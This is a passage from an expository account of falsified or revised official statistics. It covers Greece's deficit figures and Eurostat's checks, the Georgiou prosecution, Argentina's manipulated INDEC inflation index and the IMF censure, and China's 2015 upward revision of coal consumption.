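The Commission gave this account while explaining a failure of its own statistical office, so it had a motive to emphasize the powers it had not been given. But it also conceded that the stronger version would have reduced the risk of false figures, not eliminated it.

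### Ten visits and five reservations

Eurostat used the powers it had. Between 2004 and the end of 2009, it made ten visits to Greece to examine the deficit data and published five reservations. At that point, no other member state had received a methodological visit. The Commission also started legal proceedings over the Greek figures in 2004 and closed them in 2007, after Greece had taken steps to correct the methods in dispute.

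Greece kept revising its figures under this pressure. In March 2005 it first reported the deficit for 2004, the year of the Athens Olympics, as 6.1 percent of GDP. In the next seven notifications, the figure was 6.6, 6.9, 7.8, 7.9, 7.3, 7.4 and 7.5 percent. Eurostat's missions in 2008 raised the reported deficit for 2007 from 2.8 percent, just under the 3 percent limit, to 3.5 percent.

One of the reservations came from comparing two ways of calculating the deficit. Statisticians can use revenue and spending, or what the government borrowed and what it did with its financial assets, and the results should agree. In the Greek accounts for 2007, they differed by 0.6 percent of GDP. Economists later tested the digits in EU countries' figures and found Greece's the most irregular. Both findings were reasons for suspicion, but neither could be used to work out the correct deficit.

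### The 2008 deficit, reported three times in 2009

Greece first put its 2008 deficit at 4.8 percent of GDP. Eurostat again doubted the social security surplus, and on its advice the Greek authorities reduced it, which raised the deficit to 5.0 percent. Eurostat also asked about the debts of public hospitals to their suppliers. The health ministry sent official documents certifying the amounts, and Eurostat validated the 5.0 percent figure in April 2009. Because Eurostat had no audit powers, it could do little more than ask the Greek government to confirm its own figures.

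Greece reported a deficit of 5.6 percent on 2 October, two days before a general election that the opposition won. It sent a second notification, with a figure of 7.7 percent, on the afternoon of 21 October, the day before Eurostat was due to publish. Eurostat published the data with a reservation, and the ministers asked the Commission to investigate.

The table lists what each notification added to the 2008 deficit, in millions of euros, and how the Commission judged the item in January 2010.

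| Item | Added by 2 October | Added by 21 October | The Commission's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital debts | 100 | 2,500 | Earlier figures deliberately too low; the 2,500 also wrongly recorded |
| State budget balance | 0 | 710 | Major doubts about the correction |
| Tax revenue | 650 | 0 | Probably an error of method |
| Social security and local government | 600 | 0 | Greek explanation insufficient |
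| Interest | 0 | 450 | Earlier figures deliberately misreported |
| Closed off-budget accounts | 0 | 300 | Earlier figures deliberately misreported |
| DEKA, a state privatisation company | 0 | 230 | Probably an error of method |
| Debts taken over under state guarantees | 0 | 218 | Unwillingness to follow the rules |
| Cancelled swaps | 0 | 210 | Earlier figures deliberately misreported |
| Treasury accounts | 0 | 192 | Not yet possible to say |
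| EU grants | −186 | 216 | Deliberately misreported on 2 October |
| Other | 110 | 12 | – |
| Total | 1,274 | 5,038 | |

The interest payments are the clearest case of falsification. By March 2009 the debt division of the General Accounting Office, part of the finance ministry, had calculated that the correct adjustment was €495 million. The office reported €45 million to the statistics service in April, and again for the notification of 2 October. As with the Soviet whale records, the organisation that supplied the false number had the true one in its files. The office also knew in April the correct treatment for the lump sums it had received for cancelling some swaps (contracts to exchange payments with a bank), but it recorded them as revenue.

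Excluding hospitals, the items that the Commission called deliberate added about €1 billion, or 0.4 percent of GDP, to the April figure. That is less than a sixth of the €6.3 billion revision.

The hospital debts are harder to judge. A survey by the statistics service had found about €3.3 billion of unpaid hospital bills for 2005 to 2008, but the service recorded only €2.3 billion of them. The Commission considered this deliberate. After the election, the finance ministry instructed the service to add €2.5 billion, all of it to 2008, which brought the total to €4.8 billion, well above the survey's figure. The ministry gave no justification for assigning the whole amount to one year, and the statistics service objected. The Commission also thought the entry wrong. It accounted for about two fifths of the upward revision and made the outgoing government's last full year look worse.

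Another correction was made suspiciously fast. On 10 October the General Accounting Office told Eurostat that it could not finish classifying certain treasury accounts before the end of the year. It had finished by 16 October, apparently on instructions from the new government.

Between 16 and 21 October the head of the statistics service contacted Eurostat several times to allege political interference. He said that he first received figures from the General Accounting Office that put the 2008 deficit at 6.7 percent, that he was then told to send nothing until the office had met the minister, and that on 21 October he was told to send a new notification regardless of his service's objections. He had a stake in the matter, since his own service had cut the hospital debts and altered the figure for EU grants, but the Commission confirmed that the ministry had dictated the hospital entry. At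 a meeting in November 2009, the Greek officials present agreed with Eurostat that their system could not guarantee figures free from political interference.

The Commission had doubts about the figure of 7.7 percent for Greece's 2008 deficit. After more checks in 2010, Eurostat raised it to 9.4 percent.

### The change from 3.7 to 12.5 percent

A more famous revision concerns the 2009 deficit. In spring 2009 the Greek government forecast a deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP, and on 21 October the new government forecast 12.5 percent. Both figures were forecasts for a year that had not ended, and the European Commission attributed the change to the economic crisis and election-year overspending as well as accounting decisions. The spring forecast may well have been dishonest, but the 8.8-point gap, which people often cite as the size of the Greek deception, does not measure how far anyone falsified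 the accounts.

The first official figure for Greece's 2009 deficit after the year ended, published in April 2010, was 13.6 percent of GDP. It rose to 15.4 percent in November 2010. Both figures are statistics for a completed year, so the 1.8-point change is a revision in the ordinary sense.

### Why the checks failed

Eurostat noticed early that Greece's figures were unreliable, but it had trouble determining the correct ones. The Commission's report gives several reasons why.

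The EU's statistical regulation made no provision for deliberate misreporting or fraud, so Eurostat treated each problem as a question of method. When it doubted how Greece recorded EU grants, for example, it agreed a better procedure with the Greek statisticians and closed the issue. In 2009 the grants were wrong again, this time because the statistics service had changed a correct number supplied by another office, not because of any dispute over accounting. The action plan that Eurostat had negotiated with Greece from 2006 contained only technical measures, and the Commission concluded that even full compliance with it would not have prevented the false figures of 2009.

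Much of the falsification also took place in bodies whose data Eurostat had little power to check. Eurostat described its powers to do so as "almost nil". The General Accounting Office compiled the central government's figures, but the EU's statistical rules did not bind it because Greece had not designated it as a statistical authority. The hospitals kept poor records of their own debts.

Greek offices sometimes exchanged figures by telephone, without written documentation or a signature, which made it hard to establish who was responsible for a number. The Commission wanted each office to certify the data it supplied and a named senior official to take responsibility for the data. This would have made it much riskier for officials to pass on figures they knew were false, though it would not have stopped a minister determined to misreport.

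### Currency swaps

In early 2010 journalists drew attention to a different device, the currency swaps that Greece had arranged with the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 2000 and 2001 on debt it had issued in dollars and yen. A normal swap converts such debt into euros at the current exchange rate. These swaps used older rates that were more favourable to Greece, which made the debt appear about €2.4 billion smaller. In effect the bank had lent Greece the difference, and Greece would repay it through higher later payments under the swaps.

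Goldman Sachs said the swaps complied with the European rules of the time, and the Greek government agreed. If so, they began as creative accounting. But when Eurostat asked about such contracts in 2008, Greece replied that it did not use them, which was untrue. In November 2010 Eurostat added more than €5 billion to Greece's debt for 2009 because of the swaps. This raised the debt ratio modestly, and the swaps had little to do with the rise in the 2009 deficit.

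### Audits and fines

In July 2010, the Council granted much of what it had refused in 2005. Regulation 679/2010 gave Eurostat access to the accounts of government bodies at every level, including municipalities and social security funds, when it finds significant risks or problems with a country's data. This allowed Eurostat to trace hospital debts to the accounts of the hospitals that owed them.

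A second regulation, 1173/2011, introduced fines for euro countries that misrepresent their deficit or debt "intentionally or by serious negligence". It caps the fine at 0.2 percent of GDP and lets the Commission investigate on site. Because serious negligence is enough, the Commission does not have to prove that anyone knew the figures were false. The regulation covers only conduct after it took effect in December 2011, so Greece never paid a fine for its earlier figures.

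The first two fines each concerned the accounts of a single region. In July 2015 the Council fined Spain €18.93 million because the region of Valencia had failed to record health spending, much as Greece had with its hospital bills. Spain challenged the decision at the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2017. In May 2018 the Council fined Austria €26.82 million over the debts of the province of Salzburg. The Council based both fines on serious negligence. Spain's fine was less than a hundredth of the maximum, so the embarrassment probably mattered more than the money.

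### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

In August 2010 Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had made his career at the IMF, became head of ELSTAT, the new authority that replaced the discredited statistics service. In November he sent Eurostat corrected figures for 2006 to 2009, including the 15.4 percent deficit, and Eurostat accepted them without reservation. Greek prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into him in September 2011.

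The most serious accusation against Andreas Georgiou was that he had inflated the 2009 deficit. According to Greek Reporter, Zoe Georganta, a former ELSTAT board member, claimed that he had conspired with Eurostat to misrepresent the figures and so ease the decisions on Greece's bailout. The timing is strong evidence against her claim. The euro countries and the IMF agreed the first bailout in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took office, and by then the official deficit for 2009 was already 13.6 percent. A council of appeal judges cleared him twice, and the Supreme Court reversed the decision each time. The judges then cleared him a third time, although the prosecutor had recommended a trial, according to Greek Reporter. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025) dates this acquittal to 2019.

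Nikolaos Stromblos, who had run the national accounts division from 2006 to 2010, sued Georgiou for slander. His division had produced the figures that Eurostat could not validate. In a 2014 press release, Georgiou had asked why he was being prosecuted over data that Eurostat accepted when the courts had never investigated the earlier, false figures. In 2017 a court found Georgiou liable for "simple slander" and ordered him to pay €10,000. Amstat News' *ASA, International Community Continue to Decry Georgiou Persecution* explains that under Greek law a true statement can be simple slander if it damages someone's reputation. An appeal court upheld the judgment in 2021, the Supreme Court annulled that decision in 2023, and Stromblos later dropped the suit.

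Georgiou was, however, convicted of breach of duty for sending the corrected figures to Eurostat in November 2010 without putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. His defence was that the European code of practice makes the head of a statistical office solely responsible for its methods and releases. A vote would have been an odd way to settle a deficit figure, because the board could have rejected a figure that the evidence supported. A court acquitted him in 2016, but the Athens Court of Appeal gave him a two-year suspended sentence on 1 August 2017, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2018.

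In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated Georgiou's right to a fair trial. The Greek Supreme Court had given no reasons for rejecting his request to refer the question of European law to the EU's Court of Justice. The Greek government challenged the ruling that June and withdrew the challenge in July (Amstat News, 2023). Georgiou then asked for a retrial. The Supreme Court agreed to reopen the case and set a hearing for 19 September 2025, according to the American Statistical Association (2025), which had campaigned for him.

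The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported on 14 September 2026 that the Supreme Court had annulled Georgiou's conviction (*Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni*). The Greek news site bankingnews.gr described the ruling as an acquittal that ended a 15-year prosecution.

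## Argentina's inflation index and the IMF censure of 2013

In January 2007 the Argentine government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC. For most of the next nine years, INDEC published inflation rates that were about half the true rate or less. In 2013 the IMF censured Argentina for inaccurate data, a sanction it had never used before.

### How to bend a price index

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a typical household's purchases. Statisticians first survey households to find out what share of their spending goes on food, rent, transport and other categories. These shares are the weights. Every month, price collectors record what the same products cost in the same shops. The statistics office averages the price changes within each category, often with a geometric mean. With that method, if one brand of milk doubles in price and another stays the same, milk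 has gone up by 41 percent. The office then combines the categories using the weights.

Suppose food makes up 50 percent of spending, rent 30 percent and transport 20 percent. If food prices rise by 30 percent over a year, and rent and transport prices by 10 percent each, inflation is 15 + 3 + 2 = 20 percent. A government that wants to report a lower number can do so in several ways.

- Prices: the office collects food prices only in shops that have agreed to hold them down, and finds a rise of 12 percent. Inflation falls to 11 percent.
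- Weights: the office cuts the weight of food to 30 percent and raises that of transport to 40. Inflation falls to 16 percent.
- Substitutions: a cheese that cost 100 pesos disappears from the shops, and the nearest equivalent costs 120. The office replaces it with a worse cheese at 90 pesos and records a price cut.

Each of these can pass for a technical decision. An official can also simply overwrite the result at the end.

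### The takeover of INDEC

Cavallo's *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013) reports that annual inflation went above 12 percent in 2006 and that subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. The most detailed account of what happened next is Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz's *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC* (2024), an outline of the prosecution's closing argument at a later criminal trial. It presents only the prosecution's case, and the court did not convict everyone accused in it.

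The prosecutors allege that from April 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary for domestic trade, harassed INDEC's technical staff with demands, apparently including one for information about the shops in the survey. El Cronista's *Pidieron condenar a Guillermo Moreno a cuatro años de cárcel* reports the accusation that Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index, lost her job because she refused to provide that information. Statistical offices keep such information secret because a government that knows which shops are in the sample can pressure those shops alone.

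In January 2007 Beatriz Paglieri, whom the prosecutors describe as Moreno's proxy, arrived at INDEC. President Néstor Kirchner soon appointed her by decree to replace Bevacqua. The prosecutors list INDEC's weekly readings of how far prices had risen since December. The first three were 1.5, 2.1 and 2.1 percent. After Paglieri arrived, the third week's reading became 1.5 percent, and after Bevacqua and another senior official had gone, the fourth was 1.1 percent. The 0.6-point drop in the third week's reading, just as Paglieri arrived, is hard to explain by the changes that occur as more prices come in.

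The prosecutors name ten other staff who lost their posts, including INDEC's director and Cynthia Pok, who ran the household survey. Pok sued and won. On the method, the outline refers to caps and patches in INDEC's software and to data brought in from outside the usual process. The prosecutors also accuse the defendants of destroying the original database or making it unusable, which would have made it much harder to recalculate the true index later.

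Cavallo suspected that the officials used a cruder method. An index that took a third of the inflation he observed each day looked very much like the official one, and he pointed out that only a handful of people see the final total, while many handle the individual prices. Both accounts may be right, because the criminal charges cover January to August 2007 and Cavallo's data begin that October, so the officials could have switched to an easier method.

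### Provinces, private economists and supermarket websites

INDEC's index covered only Greater Buenos Aires, and several provinces calculated their own indexes, which gave results inconsistent with INDEC's. But the provinces depended on federal tax money, and by the time Cavallo wrote, seven had announced that they would stop publishing their indexes. One of the criminal charges concerned the Mendoza province data that INDEC put into its national index in August 2007.

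Private economists began tracking the prices of small baskets of goods themselves. The official annual inflation rate stayed below 9.7 percent during 2007, while expected inflation, as measured by surveys, reached 30 percent by the end of the year. The government replied that the private samples were small and unrepresentative. The samples were small, and expectations are weak evidence of how much prices have actually risen.

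The economist Alberto Cavallo, then a doctoral student at Harvard, avoided the problem of small samples by collecting prices from supermarket websites. These sites list all of a supermarket's prices, and their code marks each price with the same tags every day, so software can find and copy it. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software copied the prices daily from the largest supermarket in Argentina and from one each in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The average retailer had 20,752 products, and the Argentine data included 781 varieties of milk.

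Cavallo averaged the price changes within each category and combined the categories using official weights, except in Venezuela, where he could not sort the products into categories. He compared the result with the official figures for the same kinds of goods. These were food, drink and household products, which made up 48.5 percent of the Argentine index. The method left out rents, bus fares and most other services, so it could not measure overall inflation.

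In the other four countries, the online index came close to the official figures, which suggests that the method works. Average annual inflation in Chile was 3.00 percent online and 3.19 percent in the official data, and in Venezuela it was 27.43 and 29.38 percent. The two measures also matched closely over the whole period in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, the online rate was 20.14 percent and the official rate was 8.38 percent.

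Cavallo then looked for innocent explanations. Prices at a second supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers, also rose much faster than INDEC reported. He checked whether INDEC might have been recording the prices of goods under price controls, which the first supermarket's website labelled. The 597 products that were under controls at some point rose in price about as fast as everything else, because shops raised their prices sharply once the controls ended. The supermarket is also unlikely to have charged its online customers differently. If its online prices alone had followed Cavallo's index, those customers would have been paying about 50% more than people in its shops by March 2011.

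The online and official rates also rose and fell together from month to month, more closely in Argentina than in any of the other countries, although their levels were far apart. This suggests that whoever produced the official figure started from real price data and lowered the result, rather than making numbers up. If so, INDEC had something close to the true rate.

In February 2011 several economists received letters imposing large fines and threatening jail if they kept publishing their estimates, and most stopped. Cavallo's software ran abroad, out of the government's reach. He had been publishing its results on a website, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), which maintained an index for Argentina until February 2018. *The Economist* dropped INDEC's inflation figures in February 2012.

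### The effect on growth and poverty

Economists calculate real growth by removing the effect of rising prices from the money value of everything a country produces. Suppose that value rises from 1,000 billion pesos to 1,250 billion in a year. If prices rose by 20 percent, output at the old prices is 1,250 / 1.20 = 1,042 billion, and the economy grew by 4.2 percent. If the government claims that prices rose by 10 percent, the same calculation gives output of 1,136 billion and growth of 13.6 percent.

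Argentina's statisticians seem to have known that few people would believe the second figure. The GDP deflator, the price measure used for GDP, covers more than consumer goods. It had closely followed the consumer price index from 1994 to 2006, but from 2007 it rose much faster. Cavallo's explanation is that using the low consumer index to calculate GDP would have implied growth of more than 10 percent for several years, which the government could not have justified, and that hardly anyone follows the deflator. Anyone who did compare the two official series could see that something had changed in 2007.

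Poverty statistics depend on inflation too, because the poverty line is the cost of a basket of necessities. Suppose the line is 1,000 pesos a month and a family earns 1,100. Three years later the family earns 1,500. If prices have risen 20 percent a year, the line is now 1,728 pesos and the family is poor. But if the official inflation rate is 8 percent, the calculated line is only 1,260 pesos, and the family appears to have moved further above it.

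Cavallo reworked the official statistics using his own prices:

| | Official | With online prices |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket goods, total price rise, October 2007 to March 2011 | 35% | over 100% |
| Basic food basket, total price rise to March 2011 | 31% | 91% |
| Annual real GDP growth, March 2011 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Population in extreme poverty, early 2011 | 2.5% | 6.69% |
| Population in poverty, early 2011 | 9.9% | 25.9% |

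The growth figure is the weakest of these. It applies supermarket prices to the whole economy, including machinery and government services, and Cavallo treats it as a lower bound. The poverty figures are better founded, since poor families spend much of their income on food, and another estimate was close to them. The Catholic University of Argentina put poverty at 27 percent when the government put it at 4.7 percent, according to an *Economist* article reprinted in MercoPress' *Argentina’s socioeconomic statistics* (2013). The UN's economic commission for Latin America gave an even lower figure, 4.3 percent. *The Economist* found this odd, but the commission probably relied on INDEC's prices.

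### Who gained

The government owed money on inflation-linked bonds, whose value rises with the official index. After a year of 20 percent inflation, a bond of 1,000 pesos should be worth 1,200. If the official rate is 8 percent, it is worth only 1,080, and the bondholder loses 120 pesos to the government. Some economists also noted that an artificially low inflation forecast in the budget let the federal government keep extra tax revenue it would otherwise have shared with the provinces.

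But Argentina had also issued GDP-linked bonds, which pay extra when the economy grows quickly, so exaggerating growth could cost the government money. In September 2013 the government reported suspiciously strong growth even though, as *The Economist* noted, the figures could require it to pay bondholders several billion dollars. Holders of these bonds later sued Argentina.

A government that wanted only to cheat its creditors would have understated growth as well as inflation. Cavallo considered the savings negligible next to the damage. He thought it more likely that officials in 2007 were hiding what they took for a temporary rise in inflation, and then found it harder every year to admit the lie. In 2011 and again in 2012, the government raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent, which makes sense only if it knew that prices were rising much faster than INDEC reported.

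### The IMF procedure

Argentina announced in 2010 that it would work with the IMF on a new price index. Cavallo, writing before the censure, thought this was a way to delay sanctions. In July 2011, four and a half years after the takeover, the IMF found that Argentina's inaccurate inflation and GDP figures breached Article VIII, Section 5 of the IMF's founding articles, which requires members to supply economic data. The IMF issued a statement of concern on 17 September 2012.

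On 1 February 2013 the Executive Board decided that Argentina had not made enough progress and issued a declaration of censure. It told Argentina to correct both sets of figures by 29 September, according to an IMF press release (2013). The possible next steps were to bar Argentina from using the IMF's resources, suspend its voting rights and finally expel it, as Bretton Woods Project's *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures* explains. Argentina's economy minister called the censure an example of "unequal treatment and double standards".

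Argentina missed the deadline. That December, the IMF (2013) acknowledged this but welcomed the government's plan to introduce a new national index in early 2014. It set new deadlines for March 2014, September 2014 and February 2015 instead of moving to the next sanction. In June 2015 the Board found "material progress" but not full compliance, and the IMF (2015) gave Argentina another year.

VoxEU's *Billion Prices Project* dates the end of the manipulation to December 2015, when a newly elected government took office. Argentina then had no official consumer price index for a while. By August 2016 it had produced a revised GDP series and a new price index. The IMF (2016) accepted the GDP series as broadly in line with international standards, but the Board wanted to observe the price index for longer. The Board lifted the censure on 9 November 2016, more than five years after it had first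 found a breach (IMF, 2016).

The censure came with no fine, and Argentina kept its vote and its membership. *The Economist* called the threat of suspension or expulsion "largely empty" after the December 2013 meeting, and the later extensions support that view. The censure's effect on Argentina's reputation is hard to isolate, because lenders and journalists had stopped trusting INDEC well before the IMF acted. The censure gave Argentina a list of specific corrections, and the government made some of them before losing power. Argentina fully corrected its figures only after the people responsible for the false ones had left office.

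In its statements, the IMF called the data "inaccurate" and never accused anyone of lying. It left it to the Argentine courts to establish who had falsified the figures.

### Moreno's defence and the criminal case

Moreno has always maintained that INDEC's figures were right. In El Cronista's *Tras fallo judicial a su favor, Moreno desafía a quienes descreían*, he says the opposition orchestrated the criticism but admits that his side "lost the discussion in the public arena". He celebrated a court ruling that upheld INDEC's measurements for the second time, and challenged his critics to a technical debate. The ruling supports him, but it does not explain why Cavallo's method worked in four other countries and failed only in Argentina.

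Argentina prosecuted officials accused of distorting the index, whereas Greece prosecuted the statistician who had corrected its deficit figures. The Argentine prosecutors asked for four years in prison for Moreno and Paglieri and two years for two of Paglieri's colleagues. On 7 August 2024 the court gave Moreno a suspended three-year sentence and banned him from public office for six years. An appeals court upheld the convictions of Moreno and Paglieri in May 2025, while the two colleagues were acquitted, according to La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos*.

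Todo Jujuy lists Moreno's offences as abuse of authority and the destruction of public records. It does not list falsifying INDEC's press releases or revealing secret data, which prosecutors had also charged him with. This may be why Moreno could say after the verdict that the judiciary had found INDEC's statistics correct (quoted in MercoPress, *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence*, 2024).

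The convictions may be annulled. The defendants had argued that time had run out to prosecute them, but an earlier decision rejected that argument. In July 2026 Argentina's highest criminal court overturned that decision and ordered the trial court to rule again, Petrillo reported in *INDEC*. The prosecutor appealed and lost. By September, the trial court had to decide whether to annul Moreno's conviction, 19 years after the events, Cappiello reported in *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena* (2026).

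### The postponed index of 2026

INDEC is in another dispute, this time over its method for calculating the price index. In early 2026 President Javier Milei's government postponed a new version of the index, and INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, left. In August INDEC's workers complained that the government had been blocking the update for 184 days, according to El Ancasti's *Trabajadores del INDEC cuestionan al Gobierno por frenar el nuevo cálculo*.

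The official index showed inflation of 33.8 percent over the twelve months to July 2026. The monthly rate for July was 2.1 percent, well below the rate the city of Buenos Aires calculated for itself, as Jueguen (2026) noted in *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja y fue de 2,1%*. Some difference is normal because the city's index covers different households.

An estimate by the firm Qualy, reported in El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*, is a better guide to the size of the problem. Under the postponed method, prices would have risen by 344.3 percent since December 2023, 15.5 points more than the official figure. The price level would be only about 3.6 percent higher. Between 2007 and 2011, the equivalent gap for supermarket goods was nearly 50 percent.

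The cabinet chief, Diego Santilli, called the existing index "robust" and said it met international standards, according to Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026). Milei, however, again dismissed INDEC's data on economic activity in September, and Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026) describes renewed fears for the institute's independence. Ámbito's *INDEC* reports that the government's spokesman, Adrián Ravier, conceded later that month that INDEC's methods needed updating but ruled out any change because an election year was approaching.

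## China's 2015 upward revision of coal consumption

In 2015 China's National Bureau of Statistics raised its figures for the country's coal consumption for every year since 2000, by as much as 17 percent. China burns more coal than the rest of the world combined, so the correction added almost a billion tonnes a year to estimates of its carbon dioxide emissions. The bureau supplies energy data to the International Energy Agency, and many of the world's emission inventories rely on the agency's tables. Unlike Greece and Argentina, which made their largest corrections after a change of government, China corrected its figures under the same government that had published them. Some news reports nevertheless presented the revision as the exposure of years of under-reporting.

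### Tonnes and energy

The revision raised consumption for 2012 from 3.5 to 4.1 billion tonnes, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum*. That is an increase of about 600 million tonnes, or 17 percent. The US Energy Information Administration's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) puts the largest increase at 14 percent, measured by energy content.

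The revision raised China's reported coal consumption for 2013 by 16 percent in weight but only 13.6 percent in energy, because coal varies in quality. Ash and moisture add weight but no energy, so statisticians also express coal use in tonnes of coal equivalent, a unit of energy. The coal added after the census contained less energy per tonne, on average, than the coal already reported.

Low-quality coal cannot explain the whole series, though. According to NRDC, a US environmental group, an analysis by the research firm Bloomberg New Energy Finance found that the total for 2000 to 2012 rose by 7 percent in weight and 11 percent in energy. For the added coal alone to account for this, it would have to contain over 50 percent more energy per tonne than average coal. The bureau probably also raised its estimate of the energy in the coal it had already counted.

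CO2 emissions from coal follow its energy content more closely than its weight, so Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew (2016) started from energy in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions*. The revision added about 336 million tonnes of coal equivalent to the 2013 figure. With the carbon content they used, each tonne of coal equivalent releases about 2.6 tonnes of CO2, so the added coal accounts for roughly 875 million tonnes of CO2. Smaller revisions to oil and gas brought the total to 925 million tonnes, or 11.2 percent more than the old energy data implied. For 2000 to 2013, they found an extra 7.6 billion tonnes, or 9.2 percent. When they varied the properties of the coal over an unrealistically wide range, the increase for 2013 stayed between 895 million and 1 billion tonnes.

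The revision did not affect estimates of the total CO2 in the air, because scientists measure that directly (Physics Today, *China burns more coal than previously reported*, 2015).

### Small firms and the census

Large Chinese companies report their energy use to the authorities throughout the year. Dialogue Earth's *China's coal consumption and CO2 emissions* explains that the authorities only occasionally survey random samples of smaller firms, and that the bureau estimates the rest partly by extrapolating from the large ones. These estimates can be wrong because small firms may burn coal quite differently, and because a sample soon goes out of date in a fast-growing economy. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Variations of China's emission estimates* that such errors accumulate from year to year during rapid growth.

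About every five years, China conducts an economic census that in principle covers every firm in industry and services. The third census collected data for 2013. David Fridley, an energy researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told NRDC that the census takers gathered energy data at the lowest local levels, whereas before 2009 the national statistics bureau had only estimated consumption below the county level. The bureau then used the census results to recalculate its figures back to 2000.

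Some firms had a reason to stay out of the statistics. According to the Bloomberg analysis, most of the missing coal came from small illegal mines that the government had been trying to close, and industry outside the power sector burned most of it. Small steel mills had also been built without official approval. The old figures were therefore incomplete, as nuclear inspectors use the word, even if every large company on the bureau's list had reported correctly.

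### The apparent-consumption check

Coal that a country mines or imports has to be burned, exported or stored, so apparent consumption (production plus net imports minus any increase in stocks) should match the amount that power stations, factories and households report using. The table shows the figures for 2012 before and after the revision, in million tonnes, from the IEA's *Special data release with revisions for People's Republic of China* (2015). Differences of 1 are due to rounding.

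| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 3,401 | 3,506 |
| Net imports and stock changes | 285 | 411 |
| Apparent consumption | 3,686 | 3,917 |
| Power stations, coke ovens and other conversion | 2,554 | 2,680 |
| Energy industry's own use | 112 | 139 |
| Final consumption | 748 | 1,031 |
| Gap | 272 | 68 |

In the old figures, recorded users burned 3,414 million of the 3,686 million tonnes of coal supplied. The gap was 272 million tonnes, or 274 million in the bureau's data, more than any other country except the United States and India consumed in a year. The gap had grown from 55 million tonnes in 2009. The revision assigned most of the unexplained coal to industry, whose final consumption rose from 548 to 757 million tonnes. For 2013, the census year, the bureau's gap was 6 million tonnes.

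The check cannot detect coal that goes from a hidden mine to a hidden factory, because that coal is missing from both sides. The bureau's consumption figure for 2012 rose by more than twice the gap, so the check had revealed less than half of the missing coal.

The same check also failed for 2000, but in the opposite direction. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *7-5 Coal Balance Sheet* lists production of 998 million tonnes that year and consumption of 1,245 million, which was 264 million more than the available supply. After the first economic census, the bureau raised production by 30 percent to 1,299 million tonnes and consumption to 1,320 million, according to its *6-5 Coal Balance Sheet*. Korsbakken and colleagues attribute the large revisions for these years partly to unreported production from small mines that should have closed under national policy.

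### The provinces' figures

China's provinces publish their own coal consumption figures, and in 2012 their sum was 24 percent, or about 800 million tonnes, higher than the national total. The provinces also reported receiving a few hundred million tonnes more coal from one another than they reported sending.

The only official explanation was double counting, for instance by companies with sites in more than one province. Some foreign observers suspected that provincial leaders were inflating output and coal use to help their careers, but Dialogue Earth found little evidence of this for coal. The bureau's revision of its 2012 figure closed about three quarters of the gap with the provincial total, so the provincial total had been closer than the bureau's original figure to what the bureau now considers correct.

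The two totals almost agreed for 2013, but Hong and colleagues suspect that the provinces had incorporated the census results for that year without correcting earlier years. They note that the provinces' combined energy use fell by 0.4 percent in 2013 while the economy grew by 7.7 percent.

Both gaps were public years before the revision. By 2012 researchers had calculated that China's CO2 emissions for 2010 were 1.4 billion tonnes higher using provincial data than using national data. Satellite readings of another pollutant had also suggested that the national figures understated growth in the late 1990s.

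### From the May abstract to the November headlines

China's National Bureau of Statistics released the new data in stages. Its annual communiqué in February 2015 drew on the census. In May its statistical abstract raised the energy totals for every year since 2000 but gave no tonnages and no explanation. The full *China Energy Statistical Yearbook 2014* followed in August, or in September according to the IEA. Its preface mentions the revision in a single sentence, which attributes it to the third census.

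Specialists noticed the revision. An expert study that appeared alongside China's climate pledge that summer used the revised data, according to the University of Melbourne Climate College's *Chinese CO2 emissions may be uncertain but existing estimates are still valid*. The EIA published its note on 16 September, and Reuters reported the revision the same month, as Carbon Pulse's *China's coal use up to 17% higher than reported* (2015) mentions. The UN climate secretariat had also used the latest Chinese data in its report on countries' pledges, according to NRDC's *Seven Things You Should Know About China's Coal Consumption*.

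The wider public learned of the revision on 3 November, a few weeks before the Paris climate conference, when the New York Times published *China Burns Much More Coal Than Reported, Complicating Climate Talks* (Buckley, 2015). Buckley described the figures as newly released and noted that the increase alone exceeded Germany's annual emissions from fossil fuels. The next day, a news agency report, *China raises coal use figures by billions of tonnes* (2015), stated that China had been "underreporting its coal consumption for years". The IEA issued its revised tables the same day.

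### Under-reporting or an honest correction

China had certainly reported too little coal, so "under-reporting" is literally accurate. What the headlines left open was whether the bureau had known.

The bureau's past revisions count against it. Between censuses, its coal figures have typically been 5 to 10 percent too low, and it has almost always corrected them upwards. After two censuses, it had good reason to expect its annual surveys to miss coal, but it kept publishing low figures. It has also never explained why the 2015 revision was so large or how it recalculated the earlier years, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improved agreement came from better data and how much from what Dialogue Earth calls "targeted tweaking" of the method. Hong and colleagues cite a finding that the revisions after the second census brought China closer to its energy-saving targets. They also note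 that supply and consumption matched exactly in some provinces, which is rare in real data.

Mathews and Tan (2015), in *The Revision of China's Energy and Coal Consumption Data*, defend the bureau, blaming the errors on poor quality control and treating the publication of such unwelcome figures as a sign of openness. They also observe that the bureau raised its figures for non-fossil energy by a larger percentage than those for coal, and a government trying to look green would have had little reason to understate its hydro and wind power.

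The old gaps are further evidence against deliberate falsification, because a falsifier who controlled the production figures, the consumption figures and the provincial totals would have made them match. The bureau published all three, and anyone could see that they disagreed.

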